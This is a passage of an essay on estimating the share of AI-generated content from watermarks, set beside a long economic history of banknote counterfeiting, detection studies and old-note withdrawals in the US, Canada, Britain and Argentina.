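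A watermark meant only to estimate totals across many texts can be much weaker than one meant to identify a single text. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, modeled such a watermark on surveys about illegal drug use in which each person's answer is partly random. No single answer incriminates anyone, but researchers know the odds of a random answer, so they can correct the total for it.

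In their scheme, a secret key sorts every possible response into green or red. The software releases every green response but sometimes discards a red one and starts over. Suppose the key makes half of all human texts green, and the software keeps a red response 37% of the time, the figure for one of the privacy settings they tested. About 73% of the AI's responses will then be green. A checker who starts from a 40% chance of AI authorship and sees one green text can raise that estimate only to 49%. But if 55.8% of the texts in a large collection are green, the AI share is (0.558 − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5), or 25%.

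At that setting, their typical error was about 4 percentage points on web text. With weaker privacy and a batch of only 100 essays, it was about 11 points. Like Susser and colleagues, they expect less evasion when detection can't single anyone out.

Any such estimate still depends on coverage. With 12% of uploads marked and a survival rate of 80%, the AI share could be almost anything above that 12%:

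| Coverage assumed | Estimated AI share of uploads |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 15% | 100% |

The marks alone can't show which row is right, but if false positives are rare, at least 12% of uploads are AI-made. Susser and colleagues accept that watermarks need to reach a "critical mass" of AI content, but they think a few large providers could supply it and self-hosted models would add only trace amounts of unmarked material. That is itself an assumption about c, and it may fit students' homework better than political spam. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) counts about 190 organisations that had signed the EU's code on marking AI content by the time the legal duty took effect in August 2026, but we can't tell from a list of signatories what share of AI output they produce.

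Trends in marked content can also mislead. Suppose the AI share of uploads rises from 25% to 30%, while the share of AI uploads that carry marks falls from 60% to 40% because some users have moved to tools that don't mark. Marked uploads then fall from 15% to 12% of the total, and a site that tracked only marks would wrongly conclude that AI content was declining.

One remedy is to measure the AI share independently on a sample and use it to calculate cs. If an auditor with every company's key found marks on 3% of the web pages for which Visokay and colleagues estimated a 24% AI share, cs would be 12.5%. The auditor could use that figure for a while to track changes in the AI share from the marks alone. Any error in the style detectors would carry over into cs, and the figure would go out of date as producers and users changed their habits.

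Ye instead reports a range, and only for the share of a collection that came from one provider's watermarked model. Even then, the upper limit is 100% unless the analyst assumes something about editing, because a heavily edited AI text can look exactly like a human one. To use Ye's method, the analyst has to state, among other things, the smallest fraction of the watermark's signal that survives editing. In his trials with a true share of 20%, the range was about 14% to 38%.

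A larger collection narrows the range but doesn't correct a false assumption. In one of Ye's simulations, the assumed false-positive rate was wrong by one percentage point. The range still reliably contained the true share with 2,000 documents, but with 100,000 it had become too narrow to do so.

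## How counterfeiters respond to new banknote features

A missing security feature exposes a fake note only if someone looks for it, and counterfeiters choose what to copy with that in mind. Many settle for a rough imitation that will get past a cashier with a long queue. Mitchell writes in *Banknote Security* that in 2020 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, reported a marked increase in fakes whose makers hadn't tried to mimic the security features at all.

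Other counterfeiters go where people check less. *Background and Motivation for the Study*, part of a National Academies report for the US government's banknote printers, explains that cash handlers abroad generally examine US dollars more carefully than Americans do. Fakes for use abroad therefore have to be better, which takes a larger operation, and the authorities have had some success shutting large operations down. In 2005 they seized $20.3 million in fake dollars abroad, while $4.8 million got into circulation there. In the United States they seized $14.7 million, while $56.2 million got into circulation.

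Foreign users of US notes are not careful everywhere, though. Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* reports that Canadian police consider fake US notes easier to pass in Canada than fake Canadian ones, because people there know genuine US notes less well.

### Genuine paper with the wrong value

Some counterfeiters reprint genuine low-value notes as higher-value ones, which pass any test of the paper alone. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, describe the best-known case, a fake US $100 note printed on the paper of genuine $1 notes. They attribute it to North Korea and call it the best counterfeit ever made, good enough to fool banks.

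One popular test, a pen that detects starch, checks only the paper. In 2001 and 2002 the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing interviewed 1,423 people, including consumers, cashiers, bank tellers and police, about how they spot fakes. *Is That Real?* (National Research Council, 2006) reported that the pen came second only to the paper watermark among the ways people confirmed a suspicion. A reprinted note passes the pen test because its paper is genuine, so the cashier wrongly concludes that the note is genuine too.

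Other features tie the paper to the note's value. In 2006, on US notes with a paper watermark, the watermark matched the printed portrait, and the security strip had a different position and text for each denomination. A $5 note of that design reprinted as a $100 would show the wrong face when held up to the light. But a cashier who knows only that there should be a watermark would see one and accept the note. Mitchell cites a Dutch survey in which 75% of people knew that euro notes have a paper watermark, but only 5% knew what it shows.

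Coin World reported that counterfeiters had put the clear windows from genuine $5 polymer notes into fake $50 and $100 notes. Content Credentials can expose this kind of transfer, because the signed hash won't match if someone moves a manifest to a different picture. But this works only if software compares the hash with the picture.

### Canada's rise and fall

Between 1970 and 1976, Canada replaced its plain notes with multicoloured ones, a change that nobody could overlook. Quercioli and Smith found that, for each denomination from $5 to $100, the rate of fakes in circulation fell by 93% to 99% from its peak. The improvement was temporary. Iddon (2023) explains in *Security is in the bank note*, a history for the Bank of Canada Museum, that colour photocopiers could soon reproduce colour and fine detail easily.

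People passed 21,200 fake notes in Canada in 1992, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information with respect to the prevalence of counterfeiting*. By 2004 the annual number had reached about 553,000, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Counterfeit Canadian Bank Notes*. Inkjet printers produced 81% of the fakes. The Bank of Canada put the rate that year at 470 fakes per million genuine notes, as Kelowna Cap News reported in *Education urged for B.C. businesses in battling bogus bills*.

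The Bank of Canada issued a new series with more features, which raised the cost of a note from 6.5 to 9 cents. It also trained cash handlers and police, and paid for a prosecutor who worked only on counterfeiting. Littlefield, who held that post, estimated in *Fighting Counterfeiting Crime Through Education* (2007) that police would never investigate over 90% of counterfeiting crimes, because most fakes are discovered long after someone has spent them. He and his colleagues therefore took a kit to schools that taught pupils to recognise fakes and required each pupil to teach one other person. In 2007 the RCMP set up dedicated teams in Vancouver, Toronto and Montréal.

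| Year | Fake Canadian notes passed |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 21,200 |
| 2004 | 552,980 |
| 2005 | 402,303 |
| 2006 | 287,088 |
| 2007 | 141,501 |
| 2015 | 16,445 |
| 2024 | 22,478 |
| 2025 | 42,204 |

Canada took several measures at once, so it is hard to tell which one worked. The police teams can't explain the first half of the decline, since fakes had dropped by 48% before the teams existed. Iddon credits a holographic band added to the $5 note in 2006, after which counterfeiting of that note "dropped to nearly nothing". But the RCMP counted 16,813 fake $5 notes in 2006 and 16,382 in 2007, so the improvement must have come later. One likely reason for the delay is that counterfeiters could keep copying the older $5 note, which had no band. The RCMP observed them concentrating on older designs with fewer features.

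Some counterfeiters may also have switched denominations. Between 2004 and 2005, the number of fake $20 notes fell by about 194,000, while fake $10 and $50 notes together rose by about 48,000. Even if that whole increase came from counterfeiters switching from the $20, it offset only about a quarter of the decline.

Canada began issuing polymer notes in 2011, and by 2024 the counterfeiting rate was 9 per million notes, against a target of no more than 30, according to CCentral's *Counterfeit currency indicates national trend*. The number of fakes then nearly doubled in a year. Fake $20 notes in circulation rose from 2,911 in 2024 to 12,897 in 2025, according to the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*.

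Counterfeiters' methods also changed. In 2014, police attributed 201 of about 76,000 fakes, including seized notes, to offset printing, a commercial process. In 2025, they attributed 121,438 of about 197,000 to it. A few large seizures can swing these totals, but the shift suggests that the newer notes discouraged people with home printers more than organised groups with presses.

### Cheap printers and the dollar, and the latest euro figures

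American counterfeiters made the same shift to digital printing, but without the same surge in fakes. The National Academies reported that digital fakes rose from less than 1% of those detected in the United States in 1995 to 54% by 2005. Quercioli and Smith, who left out a large stream of fakes from Colombia, found higher shares. Between 1995 and 2004, the digital share of fakes in circulation rose from 14% to over 98% for the $20 note and from 12% to 55% for the $100 note. Counterfeiters were evidently more likely to think home printing good enough for a $20 note than for a $100 note.

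The ECB withdrew 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024. The rate fell from 18 to 14 fakes per million notes, ending a rise that began in 2021, as Mitchell describes in *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*. More than half of the fakes were €50 notes, 27% were €20 notes and 1.4% were €5 notes.

The retailers' association Retra (2026) reported that detected fakes in Britain rose from 99,000 in 2024, the lowest number in over thirty years, to 200,000 in 2025. With about five billion notes in circulation, that is around 40 per million. The Bank of England still describes counterfeiting as much lower than in 2019. The reasons it gives, listed in Retail Insight Network's *UK counterfeit banknotes hit highest level in years*, include electronic payments and police action as well as stronger features. A fall in fakes after a new series of notes can therefore be partly due to people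 using less cash.

### The economics of looking closely

Quercioli and Smith built a model to explain why counterfeiting varies so much between notes. In the model, counterfeiters decide whether to enter the trade and how good to make their fakes, knowing that better fakes cost more but pass more often. Everyone else decides how carefully to check a note before accepting it.

Anyone can take up counterfeiting in the model, so it settles where a counterfeiter just breaks even:

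notes made × share that pass × face value = production cost + expected punishment

Suppose a batch of 100 fakes costs $300, including the risk of prison. Fake $5 notes would break even if 60% of them passed, $20 notes if 15% did, and $100 notes if 3% did. If people checked hundreds as casually as fives, faking hundreds would be very profitable. More counterfeiters would then fake them, and people would start checking hundreds more closely.

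The model also describes a game among honest people, which Quercioli and Smith compare to hot potato. Someone who accepts a note loses money only if it is fake, they miss the fake, and the next person or bank catches it. Their expected loss is:

r × (1 − v) × d × D

Here r is the chance that the note is fake, v is the chance that the holder spots a fake, d is the chance that the next person catches it, and D is the note's face value. A holder who doesn't check loses little when few others check, because the next person will probably take the fake too. People therefore have more reason to check notes when others do.

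People look harder until a little more care costs as much as it saves. At that point:

r = k / (d × D)

where k is the cost of a slightly better check, measured per unit of extra chance of spotting a fake. From US data, Quercioli and Smith put k at no more than about a quarter of a cent. If d is 80%, the formula gives about 31 fakes per million for a $100 note.

Counterfeiting can't disappear in this model as long as the note is worth faking. If there were no fakes, nobody would bother to check, and faking would become profitable again. The counterfeiting rate settles at the level where people check just carefully enough that counterfeiters break even.

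Both checking effort and the quality of fakes rise with the value of the note, and effort rises faster, so people catch a larger share of the expensive fakes. The US figures fit:

| Note | Share of fakes that got into circulation, 1995–2008 | Fakes found in circulation per million genuine notes, yearly average 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 67% | 19 |
| $10 | 60% | 71 |
| $20 | 47% | 72 |
| $50 | 38% | 50 |
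| $100 | 36% | 81 |

36% of fake $100 bills passed, because counterfeiters put more work into them than into smaller bills. If fakes of every denomination had been equally good, then under the break-even rule a fake $100 would have passed one-twentieth as often as a fake $5, or about 3% of the time.

The model also predicts that fakes are rare among the lowest and highest denominations. The $1 note fits, with 2 fakes per million notes. The US figures show no decline at the top, but the €500 note had less than a tenth of the €200 note's rate. Cheaper production should also let more fakes into circulation, and the share of fake dollars that got through rose from about 10% in 1970, when police seized the rest, to about 80% by the 2000s.

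Quercioli and Smith built their model to explain most of these facts, so the facts are weaker support for it than they seem. They offer a more independent check using fakes that reach the Federal Reserve after everyone else has missed them. If people check low-value notes less carefully, the Federal Reserve should find relatively more of the low-value fakes, and this pattern holds from $1 to $50. The $100 note is an exception, perhaps because bank tellers miss excellent fakes of it.

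The model's people are also simpler than real ones. They are all equally skilled, and none of them knowingly passes on a fake.

In the model, a new security feature that makes checking easier reduces counterfeiting and raises the share of fakes that people catch. But it also lets people put less effort into checking, and counterfeiters respond with worse fakes. Counterfeits that imitate no security features, like those the Bundesbank saw, are consistent with a public that hardly checks. They are poor evidence that the features failed, since a cashier who looked would spot them at once. Tougher punishment in the model also reduces counterfeiting while making people less careful.

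### How well people spot fakes

*Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) reports a test by the Dutch and German central banks of how well 250 consumers and 261 cashiers could spot counterfeits. Each person checked 200 notes, half €20 and half €50. Twenty were fakes that had circulated in the euro area, and the researchers chose rather deceptive ones. Participants sorted the notes in five stacks of 40, without training or feedback, and knew that every stack held at least one fake. The consumers took about six seconds per note.

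| Study | Participants | Fakes caught | Genuine notes called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Germany, 2014–15 | Consumers | 79% | 8.3% |
| Netherlands and Germany, 2014–15 | Cashiers | 88% | 4.8% |
| Netherlands, 2006 | Consumers, before any training or feedback | 83% | 18% |
| Canada, 2004 | Consumers, some trained midway | 69% | 16% |

The 2004 and 2006 rows come from van der Horst and colleagues' summary of two earlier studies, one by Klein and colleagues for the Bank of Canada and one by Jonker and colleagues in the Netherlands.

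People were especially suspicious of genuine notes that looked brand new, and called 14.7% of them fake. When the genuine notes in the set were clean, cashiers caught about one more fake in every twenty, but they also mistook more genuine notes for fakes. Participants who reported checking more features caught more fakes, and everyone improved with practice.

Shops can't expect to match those high detection rates. In the experiment a tenth of the notes were fake, so about two-thirds of the notes an average cashier set aside were counterfeit. With ten fakes per million notes in circulation, the same cashier would set aside about 48,000 genuine notes for every nine fakes. No shop could turn away one customer in twenty, so cashiers must normally accept notes they would have doubted in the test, and they must miss more fakes as a result.

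How common people expect fakes to be seems to matter a great deal. In the 2006 Dutch study, where a third of the notes were fake, consumers caught 92% of the fakes over the whole test but also rejected 14% of the genuine notes. The high share of fakes was not the only cause of these results, because half the consumers had received training and all got feedback and up to fifteen seconds per note. But Van der Horst and colleagues point out that people commonly raise more alarms when what they are looking for is more frequent.

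Outside the laboratory, people may not check banknotes at all. In *The Dutch rarely check a banknote for authenticity*, the Dutch central bank (DNB) explained that people expect few fakes and trust notes from cash machines and shops. They check more closely if they have been fooled by a fake before, are buying from a private person, or find that a note feels strange. DNB also ran experiments in which people had either one second or up to ten to judge notes from pictures on a screen, by touch while blindfolded, or by sight and touch together. The combination worked best, so a feature people notice while handling a note has an advantage over one they must remember to look for.

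### Why more features may not mean fewer fakes

A 2020 survey of central banks' currency managers, reported in Central Banking's *Watermarks and intaglio printing remain top security features*, concluded that adding security features does not necessarily reduce counterfeiting. Thirty-four managers answered this part of the survey. Comparing countries can't show whether added features work, because issuers whose notes are often counterfeited are likely to add more of them. Their notes could then have many features and many fakes, even if each feature reduced counterfeiting.

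Experiments on single designs are more encouraging. The National Research Council cites Hillstrom and Bernstein (2002), who found that people spotted fakes of the redesigned US notes more easily than fakes of the older ones. The improvement was greatest for the $100 note. The council found very little good information about how well individual features work, and suspected that putting too many on one note might leave people noticing none of them. It also worried about colour, which the people in the US government's interviews checked first. Home printers can reproduce colour easily, so a cashier who was satisfied with the colour might accept a fake without checking anything else.

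Extra features don't help checkers that can't read them. Most features that people can see, such as the paper watermark and colour-shifting ink, are of little use to the machines that count and sort cash. Manufacturers told the council that the machines catch 90% of suspect notes because the magnetic pattern is wrong. A new design can create a temporary weakness if machines still expect the old one. The Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) cites an estimate that Canadian businesses spent $100 million adjusting their machines to the current series.

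In the 2008 attack on Canada's $100 note, criminals passed more than 63,700 fakes, mainly in Toronto and Montréal, even though the note already had a metallic stripe. The stripe may well have kept out less capable counterfeiters, but too few cashiers rejected the fakes that others made.

### A reason to look

Few people have much to gain from checking a banknote. Shops in the euro area receive about 120 notes a day on average, and a member of the public receives one or two. If ten notes per million are fake, a shop would receive a fake about once every two years, and a person who received two notes a day would receive one about every 137 years. The expected loss on a €50 note is 0.05 cents. If a cashier earns €15 an hour, a six-second inspection costs 2.5 cents, fifty times as much. These are averages, and a shop that counterfeiters have just visited has far more reason to check.

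Refunding fakes would remove even this small incentive, and central banks refuse to do it. The Bank of Canada expects that refunds would inevitably lead to more counterfeiting. Without refunds, people have a reason to check a note before accepting it, but no financial reason to report a fake afterwards. The National Research Council thought that many people accept the loss rather than deal with the authorities, so official counts may be too low.

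Fear of counterfeits can give people a stronger reason to check notes, but some refuse them instead. In 2001 one operation in Windsor, Ontario, put between 63,000 and 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. Only about four in 10,000 of Canada's $100 notes would have been fake, yet 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing large notes. Some were still refusing $100 notes five years later, including genuine ones, whatever their security features.

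A security feature is most useful when it is so easy to check that people check it even when the risk of a fake is small. Canada's coloured notes of the 1970s came close to this, because a cashier could hardly take one without seeing its colour. Someone who wonders whether AI wrote a paragraph has to find the right company's detector and get permission to use it, and often loses nothing by not checking.

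## Protected notes circulating beside unprotected ones

A missing security thread can't expose a fake if plenty of genuine notes have no thread either. Protected and unprotected notes have circulated together for long periods. Before the Civil War, hundreds of American banks printed their own notes, some much harder to copy than others. More recently, central banks have issued better-protected notes while continuing to honour the old ones.

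### Ten thousand kinds of money

An American banknote of the 1850s was a private bank's promise to pay the holder in gold or silver coin. The federal government issued no paper money until 1861. Weber (2014), in *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems*, counted 24 banks in 1800, 328 in 1830 and 1,547 in 1860, virtually all of which issued notes. Each bank chose its own pictures, sizes and colours. Stephen Mihm, in Commonplace's *Accept No Imitations*, puts the number of different notes in the late 1850s at more than ten thousand.

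Dillistin's *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors* quotes an 1859 guide whose publishers knew of nearly 4,000 kinds of fraudulent note, of which just over 200 were engraved imitations of genuine notes. Most of the others began as the notes of banks that had failed. Forgers got these for little or nothing, erased the name and town, and printed or pasted in the name of a sound bank. One genuine $2 note of the Central Bank of Tennessee, with a picture of ox-drawn wagons full of cotton, became a note of the Central Bank of Hightstown, New Jersey. A professional firm had engraved these notes for the failed banks, so their excellent engraving gave little protection to someone who didn't know what a particular bank's notes looked like.

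Even an issuing bank could fail to notice that its own notes had been altered. In 1819 the Bank of the State of Georgia accepted 98 of its notes from another bank and credited it with $6,900. The notes were worth only $690, because forgers had raised fives to fifties and tens to hundreds. The Georgia bank took nineteen days to detect the fraud, although it kept a register of every note it had issued. Of the supposed hundreds, 23 carried letters that it had never used on a hundred. In 1825 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Georgia bank, reasoning that a bank is bound to know its own notes.

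### Detectors, discounts and refusals

Merchants had no such register, so they bought printed guides called counterfeit detectors. In 1805 the publishers of a Boston newspaper issued a sheet describing fake notes, and the next year they issued a twelve-page pamphlet. Readers learned, for example, that fake $10 notes of a Maine bank showed the workshop near the ship without windows. Regular detectors began in about 1826, and The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters* puts the number of titles at more than eighty. In 1853 a Chicago detector cost $4 a year for twice-weekly issues or $1 a year for monthly ones.

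Weber found that a New York detector of January 1854 listed known counterfeits for 46 of the city's 58 banks and 14 of the 19 in South Carolina. For one Boston bank, the publishers advised "better refuse all 5s", which meant refusing the genuine ones too. Most detectors appeared weekly, fortnightly or monthly, so a new fake could circulate for days or weeks before a merchant read about it.

Brokers who published detectors also had conflicts of interest. Dillistin quotes an 1841 warning that some would praise a distant bank's notes in return for a deposit of $500 or $1,000. A dealer complained in 1843 that these guides made traders less careful about the money they took. Merchants also had their own rules of thumb. They considered a worn note more likely to be good than a clean one because many people had already accepted it. Banks filed notes on pins, so merchants took many pinholes in a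 note held to the light as a sign that bank clerks had often accepted it, although a counterfeiter could easily have added the holes.

Brokers bought notes issued by distant banks at a discount. An English traveller in 1817 paid 5% less than face value for Cincinnati notes in Pittsburgh and 7.5% less for Louisville notes, and attributed the larger discount to Louisville being 150 miles further away. A discount mainly covered the trouble of getting coin for a genuine note and the risk that the bank would fail before redeeming it. It did little to protect a merchant worried about fakes, who had to look the note up or refuse it.

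By the 1860s the discounts were small. According to AIER, an economics research institute, the economist George Selgin found that in October 1863 New York brokers took 2% or less off nearly all notes from outside the Confederacy, and most commonly 0.2%. Selling every Northern note in New York would have cost its holders less than 1% in total. This suggests that having many issuers was not very expensive for holders of genuine notes, but the discounts are weak evidence of how many notes were fake.

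### How many notes were fake?

The usual estimate is that a third or more of the currency was counterfeit. Nigh's post for the US National Archives, *Follow the money* (2013), gives "more than 1/3" before the Civil War, and the National Research Council gives one-third to one-half during the war. Mihm found contemporaries who claimed a tenth, a quarter or a half.

Numismatic writer Fred Reed thinks the one-third figure is badly wrong. In The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), he traces it to William P. Wood, the first chief of the Secret Service, and accuses him of exaggerating the problem he had inherited in order to excuse his failure to suppress it. *A Nation of Counterfeiters*, Early American Crime's review of Mihm's 2007 book of the same name, also says estimates of 10% to 50% are probably exaggerated.

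The evidence on how many banks had their notes counterfeited is better than the evidence on how many counterfeit notes there were. According to an 1862 estimate that Mihm cites, there were 5,902 kinds of bogus note, and only 100 of 1,300 banks had escaped counterfeiting. But forgers might have printed ten copies of one kind and ten thousand of another, and the detectors don't show how many copies of each were printed either. Counterfeiting was clearly common enough to make merchants consult a booklet before accepting a note, but nobody can reliably estimate what percentage of notes were fake.

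Blockworks' *How fake money built America* recounts Mihm's argument that people in the Midwest knowingly accepted counterfeits because genuine notes were so scarce.

### Better plates for some banks

The inventor Jacob Perkins offered banks a printing plate made of 57 hardened steel dies locked in an iron frame. Forgers found its notes hard to copy, and even harder to alter from $1 to $10. Massachusetts banks used the plate for most of their notes under $5 by 1806, and the state legislature required two new banks to adopt it. Counterfeiters eventually copied it too. An 1853 count found 887 kinds of fake or altered New England notes, 280 of them on Massachusetts banks.

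Other banks acted alone. The Philadelphia Bank redesigned its notes in 1808 and paid detectives to find the forgers. A redesign could protect the bank that made it, but forgers could switch to another bank's notes.

In 1810 the engraver Abel Brewster published a plan for making the ornamental part of every bank's notes uniform. In 1853 an anonymous New York bank teller suggested that every $1 note should show one prominent object, every $2 note two and every $5 note five, so that anyone could spot a note altered to show a higher value. Engravers at the time sometimes used the same picture on one bank's small notes and another's large ones, which made altered notes harder to recognise. The teller also wanted bankers to organise and share the cost of catching counterfeiters, but saw little effort to do so. The United States did not adopt uniform designs for all its paper money until 1929.

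Mihm blames the counterfeiting on the many designs and the lack of federal control. In a reply for the Cato Institute, Selgin argues that having many issuers was not the root of the problem, since Scotland and Canada also had competing issuers but no rampant counterfeiting. He blames American laws that kept banks small and prevented them from opening branches across the country. Where banks had branches and clearing houses, they quickly returned each other's notes for payment, so an expert soon saw each one. American banks often had an incentive to make their notes hard to return, and a New York merchant whose memoirs Dillistin quotes recalled banks choosing remote locations for this purpose.

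Selgin quotes an 1821 pamphlet that put total losses from forged Scottish notes at no more than £500 between 1815 and 1820. Scottish banks sometimes paid out on forgeries to avoid alarming the public, which gave them more reason to catch the forgers. The pamphleteer was campaigning against the Bank of England's privileges, so he had a reason to make its rivals look good. Selgin says the quantitative evidence is scarce.

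### A tax on the weaker notes

During the Civil War, Congress passed acts in 1863 and 1864 that let banks obtain a federal charter and issue a new class of "national" notes. The federal Comptroller of the Currency had the plates engraved, and notes of the same value looked alike except for the bank's name. Counterfeiters faced five to fifteen years of hard labour. In *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems*, a companion paper on these notes, Weber (2015) describes the arguments over a common design. Supporters thought even a poor judge of money would learn to recognise it, while critics pointed out that a counterfeiter could use one design to fake many banks' notes.

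Few banks joined at first, with 179 national banks operating at the start of 1864 and 676 a year later. Then an act of March 1865 imposed a 10% tax on state banknotes that any bank, state or national, paid out after a date in mid-1866, so a bank that handed a customer a $10 state note would owe the government $1. By January 1866 there were 1,614 national banks, and state notes soon went out of circulation. The better-protected notes displaced the weaker ones only after Congress made the weaker ones too expensive for banks to pay out.

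Selgin (2000), in *The Suppression of State Banknotes*, argues that Congress intended the tax to offset the inflation caused by the government's new paper money, not to improve the currency. He also argues that the public might have been better off in the long run if state banks had kept the right to issue notes. But whatever its purpose, the tax removed the notes that were easiest to abuse.

The surviving evidence suggests that counterfeiting then became less of a problem. In 1873 a Boston cashier with long experience of counterfeits estimated that his bank had seen no more than $250 in counterfeits of other banks' notes in the past year, and none of its own notes, though this was one man's experience in one city. The Secret Service had also begun pursuing counterfeiters, so the new notes and the tax don't fully explain the decline. Forgers still targeted national notes, and Dillistin shows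 a $1 note on which someone had pasted the figure 10.

### Why counterfeiters can go on making the old note

A single issuer can create the same mixture by changing its notes. When the United States introduced a redesigned $100 note in 1996, it set no deadline for exchanging the old ones. The National Research Council noted ten years later that the country had never recalled its currency or ended an old series' status as legal tender. A counterfeiter who already had good plates for the old $100 therefore had no obvious reason to attempt the new one.

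Green and Weber (1996), in *Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?*, asked whether the policy was bound to fail. In their model, each person makes one good, wants a different one, and meets one other person at random each period. A seller never wants the good that the buyer makes, so people can trade only by using money.

People in the model hold genuine old notes, fake old notes or new notes. Nobody can fake a new note. A seller can't tell a genuine old note from a fake one when a buyer offers it, but can afterwards by examining it closely. People sometimes meet government agents, who recognise every fake. An agent swaps a genuine old note for a new one and confiscates a fake without compensation. The person who loses a fake must decide whether to pay the cost of making another.

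Green and Weber looked for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody would want to depart from while everyone else kept to them. They found three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Do sellers accept old notes? | What counterfeiters do |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting persists | Yes | Replace every fake that agents confiscate |
| Old notes collapse | No, from the moment the new note appears | Stop at once |
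| Old notes fade away | Yes | Stop replacing fakes, possibly after a long delay |

The first outcome seems strange, because agents eventually replace all the genuine old notes. Every old note still in circulation is then a fake, and sellers know it. They may accept one anyway if genuine money is scarce, since refusing it means waiting for a buyer with a new note. This resembles Mihm's account of the Midwest. Green and Weber's condition for it can be written as:

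ku / (ρ + k + n) > Sc / (ρ + k)

Here u is the benefit of buying something, k is the chance in each period of meeting a seller who has what you want, and n is the chance of meeting a buyer for your own good who has a new note. S is the chance of meeting a government agent, c is the cost of making another fake, and ρ measures impatience. The left side is the benefit of buying now instead of waiting for a new note. The right side is the expected cost of losing and replacing fakes.

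Suppose k and n are both 10%, ρ is 1%, and a new fake costs twice as much as a purchase is worth. If the chance of meeting an agent is 2%, the left side is 0.48u and the right side is 0.36u, so sellers can go on accepting fakes. At 5%, the right side rises to 0.91u, so sellers refuse fakes and nobody would pay to make them. The condition also fails more easily when there are more new notes, because sellers don't have to wait as long for one.

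The sudden collapse of old notes depends on expectations alone. People accept money because they expect others to accept it, so if everyone expects others to refuse old notes, everyone refuses them. This would stop the counterfeiting, but Green and Weber doubted that policymakers would want it. Between 50% and 70% of US currency was abroad, and old $100 notes made up more than a quarter of the value of all the money in Russia at the start of 1996, so their sudden rejection would have been a severe shock.

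In the third outcome, people stop replacing confiscated fakes because a fake is no longer worth the cost of making it. As agents remove fakes, there is less money to trade with, so finding a trading partner takes longer and holding a note becomes less valuable. Green and Weber simulated one such case, in which counterfeiters replaced every confiscated fake until period 426, keeping the number of fakes constant, and then stopped. Green and Weber concluded that officials should not judge the policy a failure too soon.

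That warning is reasonable, but it would be hard to know when to stop waiting. Before period 426, no one could have told from the number of fakes that this simulation would differ from one in which counterfeiting persists. The third outcome depends on a shortage of money, which a real central bank could relieve by issuing more notes. The model also leaves out first-time counterfeiters, since only someone who has just lost a fake decides whether to make one.

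Green and Weber find that enough confiscation would stop counterfeiting even without a new note, and that introducing a new note may reduce how much confiscation is needed.

A simpler reason why old notes might become less useful to counterfeiters is that fakes make up a growing share of them as genuine ones are withdrawn. Suppose 1% of old notes are fake, much higher than the actual share for dollars, and a central bank replaces a fifth of the remaining genuine ones each year while the number of fakes stays the same. About 9% of old notes would be fake after ten years, and about 47% after twenty. But this protects people only if they notice the change and become more careful.

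### Withdrawing the round pound

To deal with fake £1 coins, Britain demonetised the old round coin, which dated from 1983. Gulf Times' *UK round pound to be ditched in October in counterfeit fight* reported the Royal Mint's 2015 estimate that 2.55% of £1 coins were fake. By October 2017, HM Treasury (2017) said that as many as one in thirty might be. Even the lower figure is more than fifty times Canada's counterfeit rate for banknotes in 2004, its worst year in the figures given earlier. With about 1.3 billion £1 coins in circulation, a rate of 2.55% implies some 33 million fakes, and people have little reason to check a coin of such low value.

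The government began replacing the round £1 coin with a twelve-sided one on 28 March 2017. According to HM Treasury's *New £1 coin becomes legal tender*, the Mint was making about 1.5 billion of the new coins, and officials had spent three years preparing businesses for the change. People could spend either coin until midnight on 15 October, when the round one lost its legal-tender status, although most high-street banks would still accept it as a deposit, according to The Royal Mint's *New one pound coin*. The Association of Convenience Stores' *Round pound coin exit circulation after October 15th* told shopkeepers that they need not accept the old coin after that date and should not give it out as change, including from self-service tills.

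After the deadline, shopkeepers no longer had the difficult job of telling a genuine round coin from a fake. They only had to notice its shape, and banks could deal with any coins that people still wanted to exchange. Around 169 million round coins, about 13% of the 1.3 billion, had not come back by August 2018, according to Which?'s *Over 169m 'round pounds' still in circulation* (2018). Withdrawal didn't require every old coin to return, because shops had stopped accepting them. It did nothing to stop criminals from trying to copy the new coin.

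This was much easier for Britain than it would have been for the United States in 1996. Most £1 coins were presumably in Britain, where people could take them to a bank. Someone in Moscow with savings in old $100 notes would have had a harder time exchanging them before a deadline.

### The small-face dollar

In Argentina, where many people buy and sell dollars informally, dealers have paid less for older $100 notes with a small portrait of Benjamin Franklin, known as *cara chica* ("small face"), than for newer ones with a large portrait. The Federal Reserve treats both as equally valid. El Cronista's *Dólar cara chica vs cara grande* reports that dealers paid 3 to 5 pesos less per dollar for small-face notes, and its *Alerta dólar* reports discounts of up to 8%. In an example from El Cuco Digital's *Dólares cara chica*, a dealer paid 483 pesos per dollar for the newer notes and 470 for the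 older ones, a discount of 2.7%.

El Trece's *Cada vez más se rechazan los billetes de 100 dólares* reports that some property sellers refuse the older notes altogether and that banks have rejected them at the counter. Customers have also complained to banks that gave them old notes. Argentina's central bank announced that customers could deposit the old notes, even torn or stained ones, but La Voz's *Dólar cara chica o cara grande* found that street dealers were still paying less for them.

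The discount looks too large for counterfeiting alone to explain. The US Treasury estimated in 2003 that fewer than one in 10,000 dollar notes in circulation were fake, with an upper estimate of 2.8 in 10,000. A 2.7% discount is nearly a hundred times the upper estimate. The Treasury's figure covers all US notes, and fakes may be more common among old hundreds in Buenos Aires, but probably not by that much. A dealer who expects the next buyer to insist on a discount has to ask for one too. As in Green and Weber's model, expectations about what others will accept can matter more than the quality of the notes. However, sellers in the model can only accept or refuse a note, not discount it.

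A discount compensates the buyer for taking an old note but does little to discourage counterfeiters, since someone who can pass a fake small-face $100 at an 8% discount still gets $92. Holders of genuine notes also lose money, even though the issuer says their notes are worth full value.

### The weakest class that people still accept

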